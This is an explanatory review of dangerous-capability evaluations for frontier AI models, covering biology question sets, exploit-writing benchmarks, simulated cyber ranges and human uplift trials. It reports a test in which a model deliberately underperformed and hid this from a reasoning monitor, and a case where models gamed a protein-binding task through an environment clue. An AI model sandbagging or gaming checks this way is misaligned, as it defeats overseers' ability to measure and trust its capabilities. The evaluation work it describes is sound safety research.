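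Models might also find shortcuts, such as noticing that true statements tend to be worded more carefully than false ones. SecureBio's updated version, VCT-v2, makes these shortcuts harder to use. GPT-6.2 Astra also scored about 61% on VCT-v2, so shortcuts probably don't explain much of its result.

Other question sets show less progress. GPT-6.2 Astra did slightly better than earlier models on SecureBio's questions about human pathogens, but worse on its molecular biology questions and on World-Class Biology. SecureBio concluded that the new model was not a distinct step up in biological capability. SecureBio also runs agent tests, in which the model carries out tasks instead of answering questions.

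### Saturation and the value of a low score

Most public biology question sets were useful only briefly. Ho and Berg found that models mostly scored below the expert level in early 2023 and clearly above it by mid-2025. By then, two of the three common sets, WMDP and LAB-Bench, were largely saturated, but VCT was not. In 2026, OpenAI used 400 WMDP questions for another purpose and reported the same normal accuracy, 84.8%, for Astra and the older GPT-5.6 Sol.

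A benchmark can saturate well below 100%. OpenAI thinks TroubleshootingBench may be approaching saturation, although Astra's raw score on it is under 50%. Scores can stop improving early if some questions are ambiguous or the grading is too strict, because even a perfect model would then lose marks.

One remedy for saturation is to change the format, as OpenAI did when it made ProtocolQA's multiple-choice questions open-ended. Astra still scored below the expert threshold on the open-ended version more than a year after Ho and Berg found LAB-Bench largely saturated. Another remedy is to write new questions. LABBench2, for example, has new questions on skills such as searching the literature and designing protocols. OpenAI's first GPT-Rosalind beat GPT-5.4 on only 6 of LABBench2's 11 tasks, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI launches GPT-Rosalind, a reasoning model built for life sciences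 research*.

A test can also stop being useful for a decision well before it saturates. VCT still separates models, but o3 passed OpenAI's 31% threshold in 2025 and later flagship models have scored higher, so another pass doesn't change anyone's judgment about whether such a model might be dangerous.

Question sets therefore work best for ruling out dangerous capabilities, because failing is stronger evidence than passing. Li and colleagues point out that a model that does well on WMDP may still be unable to combine what it knows into the steps needed to make a weapon. As a hypothetical example, suppose a model has a 20% chance of being able to seriously help an attacker, and that 95% of models with that ability would pass the test, along with 50% of those without it. A failure would lower the chance that the model has the ability from 20% to about 2%, while a pass would raise it only to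 32%.

Inferring safety from a low score assumes that the model tried. In the test with the 400 WMDP questions, OpenAI told its models to underperform, and accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told Astra to hide its underperformance, a monitor that read the model's reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the questions it had deliberately missed. Because Astra was following instructions, the test does not show that it underperforms of its own accord. But OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch a model that tried to underperform covertly. A low score from a strong model would therefore be weaker evidence of safety than the same score from a weak one.

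### Predicting unpublished experiments

In all the sets above, the expert who wrote each question already knew the answer. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra includes an exploratory test, Bio-Probe, in which the answers come from experiments. According to the description quoted in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026), OpenAI collected 21 results that seven academics obtained in 2025 or 2026 and had not made public. The model receives a hypothesis and the background to an experiment, and estimates the probability that the experiment supports the hypothesis.

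The model's training data cannot have included these results, so the model has to infer them from information about similar systems, as a scientist does when deciding which experiment is worth funding. Perfect accuracy is impossible because some experiments have results that nobody expects.

Probabilities also need a different kind of score. A common method squares the gap between the forecast and the outcome, with 1 for a supported hypothesis and 0 for an unsupported one, so lower scores are better. A forecast of 90% scores 0.01 if the experiment supports the hypothesis and 0.81 if it doesn't, while a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25. The method therefore penalizes confident mistakes heavily, and such mistakes would also be costly for a laboratory that acted on them.

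With 21 results, luck plays a large part. If each result settled one hypothesis, random guessing would get at least 14 right about 9% of the time. Scientists may also prefer to test hypotheses they expect to hold, in which case a model that always answered "probably" would appear more skilled than it is.

*SciPredict*, a larger test of the same ability, suggests that it is hard for people too. It uses studies in physics, biology and chemistry that appeared after March 2025, later than the training data of the models tested. The models predicted the outcome correctly 14% to 26% of the time, and human experts did so about 20% of the time. The models were no more accurate when their stated confidence was very high. Neither group was accurate enough to guide laboratory work reliably, so beating the experts means less here than on VCT.

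Predicting which ideas will work would help an expert who wanted to design a new pathogen, but not a novice copying a known one. OpenAI presents Bio-Probe as a way to explore whether a model could help researchers choose hypotheses, but the test is far too small to support a decision about a threshold.

### Troubleshooting knowledge and hands-on skill

VCT is the best case for treating question sets as evidence about weapons. Laboratory work with viruses often fails for reasons that textbooks don't cover, and OpenAI regards tacit knowledge and troubleshooting as among the main obstacles for a novice. VCT tests that knowledge in the kind of work needed to create an animal virus. Specialists with internet access got most of the questions wrong, so a model that outperforms them provides something that a search engine does not. Ho and Berg are generally sceptical of inferring uplift from multiple-choice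 tests, but they think VCT is much more informative than WMDP or LAB-Bench.

Critics reply that part of a virologist's skill is physical. People learn by practice how to handle cells without killing them, and no written question can test whether someone has learned it. A model could explain the technique perfectly to a person who then fails at it repeatedly.

Ho and Berg accept that the question sets miss this, but they think critics make too much of it. Virologists do not seem to rank manual skill above the other obstacles, and much tacit knowledge can be put into words once somebody asks the right question, so a model that can explain why an experiment failed removes one obstacle even if it cannot improve anyone's manual skill. That seems right, though laboratory trials are needed to show how much the remaining obstacles matter, and some of them, such as getting access to equipment, have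 nothing to do with skill.

Answering such questions is also different from coaching a beginner. As Cai points out, VCT covers only a single exchange. A virologist has already noticed what went wrong, decided which details matter and written them down, and the options list the possible explanations. A beginner may not realize that the cells look wrong, or may leave out the one detail on which the diagnosis depends. The beginner must then carry out the advice, report what happened and ask again, perhaps for weeks. A high score is direct evidence that a model can inform someone who asks a good question, but it takes an inference to conclude that the model could coach someone who doesn't know what to ask. OpenAI treats that inference as provisional. It classed Astra as High for biology as a precaution, and said that further uplift studies in wet labs might change that conclusion.

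## Success at tasks the model carries out itself

In an agent test, the model is given a goal and some tools. It repeatedly runs a command, reads the output and decides what to do next, normally without human help. Most of the published evidence on cyberattacks comes from these tests, as does a growing part of the evidence on biology.

### The parts of an agent test

*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical set-up, with 898 tasks based on known flaws in real software. Each task gives the model the program's source code, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it. The model has two hours and one attempt to develop that input into an exploit that makes the program run the attacker's code. It works through a coding tool such as Claude Code and attacks a separate, isolated target.

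The target holds a random piece of text, called a flag, that the model can read only by running code with privileges it should not have. Submitting the correct flag shows that the attack worked. A second AI agent then reads the record of the run and checks whether the model used the intended flaw. Wang and colleagues compared two such agents with human experts on 58 runs. One agent's verdicts matched the experts' on all 58 runs, and the other's matched on 56.

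Counting only the flags that the judge decides were captured through the intended flaw changes the results a lot. GPT-5.5 captured 210 flags, but 90 of them through a different flaw. GLM-5.1 captured 11 flags and Claude Opus 4.7 captured 9, but GLM-5.1 used the intended flaw for only 4 of its flags, while Claude Opus 4.7 did so for 7. The stricter count suits a defender who wants to know how serious a particular flaw is. The total number of flags is arguably the better measure of danger, because an attacker would not care how the model got in.

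A short time limit also understates what models can do, especially strong ones. When Wang and colleagues extended the limit to six hours, Claude Opus 4.6 made almost all its progress in the first 30 minutes, while Claude Mythos Preview was still solving new tasks well after two hours.

*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) limits the model to 300 turns instead of a fixed time. A turn is one round of thinking and one use of a tool. Lee and Brumley argue that a time limit penalizes models whose provider is slow that day, and they point to an eightfold spread in turns between models on ExploitGym.

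That spread is weak evidence for their argument. Claude Opus 4.7 made the fewest calls per task and stopped after 14 minutes on average, long before the limit. It often stopped because it concluded that the flaw was not exploitable, and it solved fewer tasks than the older Opus 4.6. A low score can therefore reflect stopping early, which a different prompt might fix, as well as a lack of skill.

### Tasks, steps and complete chains

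Agent tests report success in three main ways:

- The share of tasks solved counts each task as a pass or a fail, as ExploitGym does.
- The number of steps completed gives credit for progress along a chain, such as stealing a password on one machine and using it to reach the next.
- Whole-chain completion is the share of attempts in which the model gets from the first step to the last.

The most useful measure of success depends on the attacker. For a novice, it is whether the model completes the whole attack, because a novice can do little with one that stalls two-thirds of the way through. Partial progress matters more when the attacker is an expert who might finish the job by hand. Wang and colleagues warn that sophisticated attackers could turn a model's incomplete attempts into working exploits.

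Evaluators must also choose between the success rate per attempt and pass@k, the chance of at least one success in k attempts. If a model has a 10% chance of success per attempt and the attempts are independent, pass@12 is 1 − 0.9^12, or about 72%.

The calculation assumes that failures are random. If a model instead always solves the same 10% of tasks and never solves the rest, its average success rate is also 10%, but after 12 attempts at every task it will still have solved only 10% of them.

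The same pass@k score can correspond to very different success rates per attempt. In SRE-Bench, a model works out what a program does without seeing its source code. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra solved 99.2% of the challenges at pass@4, meaning at least once in four attempts, and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 68.7%. Sol's success rate per attempt could be anywhere from about 17%, if it solved each of those challenges only once, to 68.7%, if it solved them on all four attempts.

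Publishing both the number of tasks a model solved at least once and its average success rate avoids ambiguity. Irregular, a security company that tested Astra for OpenAI, did this for CyScenarioBench, a set of ten long attack tasks. Astra solved nine of the ten at least once, and its average success rate was 59%.

### From hacking puzzles to working exploits

Capture-the-flag puzzles were the standard cyber test for a long time. Before April 2025, no model could solve the expert-level puzzles in UK AISI's collection. A year later, Claude Mythos Preview solved them 73% of the time, according to UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. OpenAI stopped using its capture-the-flag set when it tested Astra because the set had become saturated.

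OpenAI now relies partly on ExploitBench and ExploitGym. Astra scored 100% on the first and 42.4% on the second, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*. The two percentages measure different things:

| | ExploitBench | ExploitGym |
|---|---|---|
| Targets | 41 flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript | 869 flaws in ordinary programs, V8 and the Linux kernel |
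| Starting material | Description of the flaw and the patch that fixed it | Description of the flaw and an input that triggers it |
| Standard defences | On | Off in the original study's main runs |
| Partial credit | Yes | No |
| Attempts | Five, combined by OpenAI | One in the original study |
| Astra's score | 100% | 42.4% |

ExploitBench awards credit on a sequence of 16 capabilities, from reaching the faulty code and causing a crash to arbitrary code execution (running any code the attacker likes). The grader checks the steps in between with small challenges. For example, it hides a random number in memory and requires the exploit to read it, so the model cannot pass merely by claiming to have control.

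In May 2026, Lee and Brumley found that Mythos Preview, which was not publicly available, achieved arbitrary code execution on 18 of the 41 flaws. Among eight public models, only GPT-5.5 achieved it, on one flaw and only when run in OpenAI's own coding tool. Astra got its perfect score less than four months later.

OpenAI gives full credit for a flaw if any of the five attempts achieves arbitrary code execution, so the score does not mean that every attempt succeeded. If attempts were independent, a model with a 70% chance of succeeding on each attempt at every flaw would still get a perfect score about nine times in ten.

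In one run, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then recalled a different published flaw and used it to break in. This supports OpenAI's suspicion that Astra had seen some of the answers in training. On OpenAI's second set, which contains only flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended, Astra scored 39.0% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 11.5%, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*.

Memorization may not explain the whole drop from 100% to 39%. The 100% combines five attempts at each flaw, whereas OpenAI describes the results on the second set as rates of arbitrary code execution, which may be averages over attempts. The newer flaws may also be harder to exploit. The comparison between the two models is more informative and shows a large improvement on flaws that neither is likely to have seen.

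A score of 42.4% on ExploitGym may be closer to the maximum than it looks, because nobody has shown that every flaw in the set is exploitable. All the runs by Wang and colleagues together solved 239 of 898 tasks, or 27%. Astra alone did better, but OpenAI used a slightly smaller, updated set and limited the model's output instead of its time.

Most of these exploits would fail against a normally protected system. Wang and colleagues switched the standard defences back on and repeated the tasks each model had solved. Mythos Preview still succeeded within two hours on 45 of 157 tasks, and GPT-5.5 on 21 of 120.

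The evidence on the hardest targets is mixed. Irregular gave Astra 226 challenges in finding and exploiting flaws in real software and hardware. Astra solved 86 and Sol solved 34, but neither model broke into a fully hardened target. Astra did succeed against a hardened browser and operating system in OpenAI's expert-led assessments, where it could use up to 64 subagents and work for many hours. Differences in effort or in what each tester called hardened may explain the different results.

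### The Last Ones

Writing an exploit is only one part of an attack on an organization. UK AISI's cyber range "The Last Ones" simulates a longer operation against a company network. It has 32 steps grouped into nine milestones and ends with the theft of data from a protected database, according to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026). The model has to scout the network, steal passwords, move between machines and figure out how unfamiliar software works.

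The model starts with access to the network and a standard set of hacking tools. It can use up to 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write. UK AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete the task.

UK AISI published results in April 2026 and added new ones in May, in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*:

| Model | Average steps, out of 32 | Full completions |
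|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (April) | 16 | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, earlier version (April) | 22 | 3 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version (May) | Shown only in a chart | 6 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 (May) | Shown only in a chart | 3 of 10 |

In the April figures, Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps over ten attempts, or 220 in total. The three complete attempts account for 96 of those steps, so the other seven averaged about 18, only slightly more than Opus 4.6. Most of Mythos Preview's lead came from the few attempts in which it got past the obstacles that stopped it in the others.

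Average steps and full completions rank these two models in the same order, but the two measures can rank models differently. Suppose one model finishes four attempts in ten and stalls after nine steps in the rest, while another reaches step 24 every time and never finishes. The first averages about 18 steps and the second 24, so the second ranks higher on average steps even though only the first completes an attack.

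A small improvement at each step can also make a model much more likely to finish. If all 32 steps were equally hard and one failure ended the attempt, a model with a 95% chance of passing each step would complete about 15 steps on average and finish 19% of the time. At 98%, it would average about 23 steps and finish 52% of the time.

On the same assumption, Opus 4.6's average of 16 steps would imply about two completions in ten attempts, and Mythos Preview's 22 would imply four or five. Both models finished less often than that. Ten attempts are too few to prove much, but the results fit a chain in which a few steps are much harder than the rest. For such a chain, the points where attempts stopped are more informative than the average number of steps or the completion rate.

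With so few attempts, the improvement between the two versions of Mythos Preview is also uncertain. A model with a true completion rate of 45% would finish three or fewer attempts out of ten about a quarter of the time, and six or more about as often. There is other evidence of progress from UK AISI's second range, Cooling Tower. The newer version completed it in 3 of 10 attempts, while the earlier version had never completed it.

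Cooling Tower simulates an attack on industrial equipment. UK AISI interpreted the earlier failure cautiously because the model had got stuck in the office part of the network, so it had not really been tested on the industrial part. A single pass-or-fail result would not have shown where the model got stuck.

### Biological tools, designs and simulated laboratories

Most of the work in biology happens outside a computer, so evaluators have no close equivalent of a cyber range. They test the parts a model can do with software, or they simulate the laboratory.

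SecureBio's ReproBAIT tests whether an agent can rebuild a published biological AI tool from the scientific papers that describe it. The score is the rebuilt tool's performance as a percentage of the original's. The helpful-only version of Astra averaged 83% over six tasks, compared with 69% for Sol. GPT-6.2 Astra's scores ranged from 77.9% to 106.6%, so at least one of its rebuilt tools outperformed the original.

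Some scientists might withhold a biological tool because others could misuse it. A high ReproBAIT score suggests that withholding the tool would offer less protection if the paper describing it were public. The test does not measure what someone could do with the tool, which may take an expert to run well.

A second SecureBio test measures how well a model can evade DNA order screening. Helpful-only versions of Sol, Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 72.6%, 72.8% and 69.8%, so the newest model did slightly worse than the two before it.

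These figures are average grades across responses, so they don't measure the share of dangerous orders that would get through. One of GPT-6.2 Astra's responses was the first to receive full marks, but SecureBio's experts doubted that it would be efficient or reliable enough in practice. With production safeguards on, Astra refused every request in the test.

Models have done much worse on design tasks. OpenAI used four tests to judge whether Astra had reached its Critical threshold for biology, and Astra fell short on all of them. In one, the model studies 5,000 altered versions of the gene-therapy virus AAV and ranks 1,100 others by how well they package their genetic material. Astra's ranking had a correlation of 0.528 with the laboratory results, where 1 is a perfect match. OpenAI's provisional threshold is 0.600, and a simple method using an older protein model scores 0.288.

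In a test that OpenAI is now retiring, the model had to identify which of five candidate proteins would bind to a target, without knowing how many would. Some intermediate versions of the model discovered that exactly one would, because the name of a setting in the environment contained "single_true". An agent can inspect its environment, so evaluators have to check it for accidental clues as well as checking the question.

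For GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI added EUREKA-Bench, which tests whether the model can invent new methods for prediction problems in computational biology. According to the description Turner quotes, OpenAI measures each method's accuracy on unseen results and grades its novelty separately. Both measures are necessary because a model could score well on accuracy with a textbook method, or on novelty with a useless one. Grading novelty is harder to automate than checking predictions because it requires judging what counts as a new idea.

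Sequitur Research's simulation is the closest of these tests to a complete biological project. The model had to modify the DNA of three harmless organisms and plan how to check the results, work that would take weeks in a real laboratory. It designed the experiment, operated simulated instruments, recovered from mistakes and interpreted data without guidance after the start.

The simulation assumed an advanced, well-resourced facility, so success would be more relevant to an attacker with access to an automated laboratory than to someone working in a garage. A simulated experiment can fail only in ways its designers anticipated, while in a real laboratory cultures become contaminated and equipment breaks for reasons that may take weeks to find. OpenAI has not set a threshold for the test, so no score on it would automatically count as dangerous.

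### AI research and influence campaigns

Tests of AI research use a scale on which the model competes with existing work. In PostTrainBench Lite, the agent receives a small language model that its makers have not yet tuned to follow instructions. It has five hours and one specialized AI chip to improve the model's score on a chosen benchmark. OpenAI calculates the result as follows:

reward = (agent's score − original model's score) / (official tuned version's score − original model's score)

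For example, if the original model scores 20, the official tuned version scores 70 and the agent's version scores 50, the reward is the agent's 30-point gain divided by the official version's 50-point gain, or 0.6. OpenAI limits the reward to between 0 and 1 and gives zero to an agent that cheats, such as by training on the test questions.

Because of the upper limit, an agent that merely matches the official version gets the same score as one that far surpasses it. The measure therefore doesn't capture improvements beyond the original developers' tuning, and such improvements would be especially relevant to the danger that AI speeds up its own development.

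MLE-Bench Revised uses 72 problems, most of them from public machine-learning competitions. The agent may submit up to three times and see its score before it continues. OpenAI ranks the result against strong solutions that it generated with extra computing power. An agent that ranks in the middle has matched a typical reference solution, but its rank doesn't show how it would compare with a human competitor.

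OpenAI also tests models on 41 real bugs that took its researchers hours or days to resolve. Astra scored 78.05%, which corresponds to 32 bugs and is still below the level OpenAI associates with its High threshold for AI self-improvement. All these tasks have a clear goal and a way to check the answer, whereas much of a researcher's work is deciding what is worth trying.

Anthropic's simulated influence campaign, described earlier, is the persuasion test most like a cyber range. The model has to plan and carry out a campaign, which covers more of the work than writing a single persuasive message.

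The main weakness of the influence campaign test is that its targets are simulated. A cyber test can check directly whether code runs on the target, and a simulated machine can run the same software as a real one, but a simulated voter is only a guess about how people would react. The influence test is therefore better evidence that a model can organize a campaign than that the campaign would change anyone's mind.

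### Defenders, surprises and human partners

These tests mainly cover executing, one of the eight contributions to harm. They also cover parts of designing, as when a model writes a new exploit or predicts which altered virus will work. There is less evidence on concealing. It includes the DNA-screening score and some of Irregular's short challenges. Astra averaged 52% on the evasion challenges and 100% on both the challenges in exploiting flaws and those in simulated network attacks.

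A real intruder also has to evade defenders, but UK AISI notes that its cyber ranges have no active defenders and that the model isn't penalized for setting off alerts. It concludes only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access.

The absence of defenders makes pass@k especially misleading. Suppose each failed attempt carried a 20% chance that defenders would notice and shut the attacker out for good. The model with a 10% chance of success per attempt would succeed within 12 attempts only about 35% of the time, instead of 72%.

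One remedy is to add a defender to the simulation. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) describes networks that a Claude Opus 4.6 agent attacks both with and without a second Opus 4.6 agent defending them. Comparing the results can show how much a defender affects the attacker's success, although an AI defender may react faster than a human team and miss things that people would notice.

Real targets also contain obstacles that nobody planned. The Last Ones has a route through the network that its builders know will work, but a real network may have no such route. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that UK AISI's later range, Zero Energy, has no planted route, though it still has no security team that responds.

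OpenAI's expert-led browser test shows that a test target can easily differ from the real product. Astra produced a working attack after 29 hours, but the experts then found that their copy of the browser lacked some of the protections in the public release, so the result looked better than it was. They asked Astra to adapt the attack to the official version, and it did so in another 12 hours.

In that test, OpenAI allowed its experts to supervise for safety but not to offer ideas. The test therefore measured what the model can do alone, which is right for a threshold that refers to attacks without human intervention. But OpenAI writes that most research of this kind pairs an agent with a person, who supplies ideas and steers it away from dead ends. A skilled attacker working with Astra might therefore achieve more than Astra did alone.

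The size of that gain is hard to predict. Lee and Brumley gave models targeted feedback as they attempted ExploitBench, and the feedback helped some models and hurt others. A novice might likewise add nothing, or might interrupt a promising attack because the output looked wrong. To measure the gain, evaluators have to compare what people achieve with and without the model.

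## Trials that compare people with and without AI

An uplift trial is designed like a clinical trial. Researchers recruit people who resemble the attackers they are worried about and randomly assign them to a control group, which has only the internet, or to a group that also has an AI model.

Random assignment matters because volunteers differ in skill and motivation. If they could choose their group, the most motivated might all choose AI, and the effect of their effort would look like an effect of the model. Random assignment tends to spread such people evenly between the groups, although in a small trial one group may still end up stronger.

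Keeping the control group away from AI has become difficult. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) used firewalls to block chatbots and the AI summaries in search results. Four of the 76 people in the control group still reported using AI occasionally, though excluding these four did not change any conclusion.

Graders should not know which group a piece of work came from, because someone who expects AI to help may grade AI users' work too generously. Hong and colleagues ran a laboratory trial, so they could mix samples from both groups before testing them. Written work is harder to disguise, since an experienced grader may recognize a model's prose.

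Researchers normally include everyone in the AI group in their analysis, even people who barely used the model. They therefore measure the effect of having access to AI, which may be smaller than the effect of using it well.

### Difference, ratio and odds ratio

Suppose that 25% of the control group and 62.5% of the AI group succeed. The difference is 37.5 percentage points, and the ratio is 62.5/25 = 2.5. The odds ratio compares the odds of success, which are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure:

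odds ratio = [p(AI) / (1 − p(AI))] / [p(control) / (1 − p(control))]

Here the odds rise from 1/3 to 5/3, so the odds ratio is 5.

An odds ratio compares odds (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure), but readers easily mistake it for a ratio of chances. UK AISI's study of virus-recovery protocols had an odds ratio of 4.7. If 10% of the control group succeeded, their odds were 1/9, or 0.11. Multiplying by 4.7 gives the AI group odds of 0.52, which is a chance of 0.52/1.52, or about 34%. If 40% of the control group succeeded, the same calculation gives the AI group a chance of about 76%.

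| Control group | AI group | Difference | Ratio | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 34% | 24 points | 3.4 | 4.7 |
| 40% | 76% | 36 points | 1.9 | 4.7 |
| 25% | 62.5% | 37.5 points | 2.5 | 5.0 |

The first two rows have the same odds ratio, but among 1,000 attackers AI would add about 240 successes in the first row and 360 in the second. An odds ratio is hard to translate into harm without knowing the control group's success rate.

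### Written answers and attack plans

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes an early trial with 50 biologists who had PhDs and laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. Half of each group could use GPT-4. Everyone had up to five hours for five written research tasks, which covered the stages from choosing a biological agent to releasing it. An outside specialist graded the answers without knowing who had used the model.

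Access to GPT-4 raised average accuracy by 0.88 points on a 10-point scale among the experts and by 0.25 among the students. The larger gain among experts may not be due to their expertise, because the two groups used different versions of the model. The experts' version answered dangerous questions directly, while the students had the standard version, and some spent much of their time trying to get around its refusals.

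Neither gain was statistically significant, so OpenAI could not confidently rule out chance. This result depended partly on the number of comparisons. Testing many differences at the usual 5% level will produce some "significant" ones by luck, so OpenAI used the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of comparisons. Five measures, five tasks and two groups would make 50 comparisons, each of which would have to pass at the 0.1% level. OpenAI says in a footnote that the difference in total accuracy would have been significant if it had tested only that.

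The correction protects against false alarms, but OpenAI pointed out that overlooking a dangerous model could do far more harm than a false alarm, so the usual conventions may be wrong for this purpose. It described the result as at most a mild uplift and did not claim to have shown that there was no uplift.

*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) describes a RAND exercise in which twelve teams of three played attackers, such as a doomsday cult, in four scenarios. In each scenario, one team had only the internet, and two teams also had one of two unnamed models from the summer of 2023. Three extra teams with different backgrounds also used a model. The teams had seven weeks to write a plan for a biological attack, and each member could work up to 80 hours.

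Four biology specialists and four security specialists scored each plan from 1 to 9. Mouton and colleagues combined the biological and operational scores with a geometric mean, which gives a low score to a plan that fails on either. A plan that scores 9 and 1 gets √(9 × 1) = 3, whereas an ordinary average would give it 5.

Mouton and colleagues found no significant difference between plans written with and without AI, but only four teams worked without a model, so one unusually good or bad team could have changed the result. They thought that differences between team members probably affected the scores much more than access to AI did.

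Walsh (2024) argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that RAND and OpenAI may have overstated their results. The RAND teams wrote plans and OpenAI's participants looked up information, so neither trial could show whether AI affects the overall risk of an attack. A model that does not improve a plan might still help someone fix a failed experiment.

### Later trials and the ceiling on a ratio

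*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) reviews the published trials of AI assistance with harmful tasks. Meta ran two of these trials for Llama 3. In one, people planned chemical or biological attacks, and in the other, 62 Meta employees attempted a hacking challenge both with and without the model. Comparing each person's two attempts removes differences in skill between groups, but practice can improve the second attempt. Meta found no significant effect in either trial.

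Two of Anthropic's trials, one with ten people per group and the other with eight, also found no statistically significant effect. Trials this small can miss very large effects. If the smaller trial had scored people only as succeeding or failing, and two of eight had succeeded without AI and six of eight with it, the difference would not have been significant at the usual level.

Vaccaro and colleagues list clearer results from three other Anthropic trials, expressed as the AI group's score divided by the control group's:

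| System card | Task | Model | Ratio | Significant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Plan to acquire a bioweapon | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2.1 | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4 | Plan to acquire a bioweapon | Claude Opus 4 | 2.5 | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4 | Plan to acquire a bioweapon | Claude Sonnet 4 | 1.7 | No |
| Claude Opus 4 | Plan to acquire a bioweapon | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.5 | No |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Reconstruct a virus | Claude Opus 4.5 | 1.97 | Not stated |
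| Claude Opus 4.5 | Reconstruct a virus | Claude Opus 4 | 1.82 | Not stated |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Reconstruct a virus | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.32 | Not stated |

Within each trial, the more capable models helped people more. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet's ratio was 2.1 (statistically significant) in the first trial and 1.5 (not significant) in the second, on what appears to be the same kind of task. Different participants or chance could explain the change. Either way, the gap between 1.82 for Opus 4 and 1.97 for Opus 4.5 is too small to be good evidence of progress.

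The control group's score also limits how high the ratio can go. In the trial for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic's threshold was five times the control score, which was 25%. If the scale stops at 100%, a perfect score would give a ratio of only 4, so no model could reach the threshold. Opus 4's ratio of 2.5 corresponds to a score of about 63%, which looks much more serious against a maximum of 4 than against a threshold of 5.

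If the control group scores a fraction c of the maximum, the ratio of the AI group's score to the control group's cannot exceed 1/c. A fivefold threshold can therefore be reached only if the control group scores 20% or less. If the control group scores 50%, even a perfect score by the AI group is only double that. A developer could avoid this problem by also setting a threshold for the AI group's score, because a group that reliably writes excellent plans is a concern regardless of how the control group scores.

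The two later trials in Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview still involved written protocols and scenarios, so they don't show what people could do with the same help in a laboratory.

### Eight weeks in a laboratory

*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) argued for tests with clear control variables and realistic conditions. *AI Could Pose Pandemic-Scale Biosecurity Risks* (Pannu, Gebauer and colleagues, 2024) describes an early hands-on study at Los Alamos National Laboratory, where people asked GPT-4o for help with standard work such as keeping cells alive. According to Hong and colleagues, the few early laboratory studies were short or had at most ten participants.

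Their own trial, the wet-lab study with 153 participants, took place in the summer of 2025. Most participants were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. They could attend 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory in Massachusetts. The Frontier Model Forum was one of two funders but had no authority over the design.

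Participants attempted five tasks that model making a virus from its genetic sequence. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a type of virus used in gene therapy. Staff set a goal for each task but gave no instructions, and participants had to pick their materials from a list that included useless ones. The AI group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers switched off.

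Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62.

AI may have helped with parts of the work. In the AI group, 69% of people succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of the control group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner. Among people who attended nearly every session, the difference was significant (80% against 63%), but that comparison is slightly less reliable because being in the AI group might have affected who kept attending.

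Hong and colleagues then broke four of the tasks into 22 steps. For 21 of these steps, the share of participants who completed the step was larger in the AI group than in the group without AI. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because anyone who reaches a late step has already passed the earlier ones. A few strong participants can therefore put their group ahead at many steps at once.

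Hong and colleagues also combined all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI multiplies the chance of success at a typical task of this kind by 1.42. The 95% credible interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, which means the true value has a 95% probability of being in that range if the model is right. Under the same model, the probability that AI helps at all is about 86%. They planned this analysis after seeing how few people had succeeded, so the result is best treated as a reason to run a larger trial.

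### What a null result can exclude

Statistical power is the chance that a trial will detect an effect of a given size if the effect exists. It depends on how many people take part and how many of them succeed. Hong and colleagues had planned for about 19% of the control group and 40% of the AI group to finish the core tasks. In a separate survey, specialists and experienced forecasters predicted 12% and 27%. Only nine people across both groups finished, so the trial had much less power than intended.

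Hong and colleagues calculate that, at the control group's actual success rate, the trial had a 36% chance of detecting an odds ratio of 2 and a 73% chance of detecting an odds ratio of 3. If AI had doubled the odds of completion, raising the rate from 6.6% to about 12%, the trial would have missed the effect nearly two times in three. A rough calculation suggests that the trial would have needed about 440 people in each group to have a 90% chance of detecting it.

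Still, the data fit poorly with effects larger than the upper end of the confidence interval, 2.62, which would mean that AI raised the completion rate from 6.6% to about 17%. An odds ratio of 4.7, as in UK AISI's study of written protocols, would have raised the rate to about 25%. About 19 people in the AI group would then have finished, but only four did.

These models probably did not drastically change these novices' chance of finishing within eight weeks, but the trial does not rule out that they doubled it.

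### Why a better plan may not lead to a finished experiment

In UK AISI's study, people only had to produce a document. A model can write much of a protocol, so its user may only have to ask for it and submit it. In a laboratory, someone has to follow the protocol, notice when it goes wrong, and recover.

Even if AI gave the same relative help in both settings, only the study of protocols might detect it. Suppose AI raises the share of people with a workable protocol from 10% to 34%, and one in ten people with a workable protocol can carry it out. The share who finish then rises by the same ratio, from 1% to 3.4%. But in a trial the size of Hong and colleagues', the expected number of successes would be about one without AI and three with it, and chance alone often produces a gap like that.

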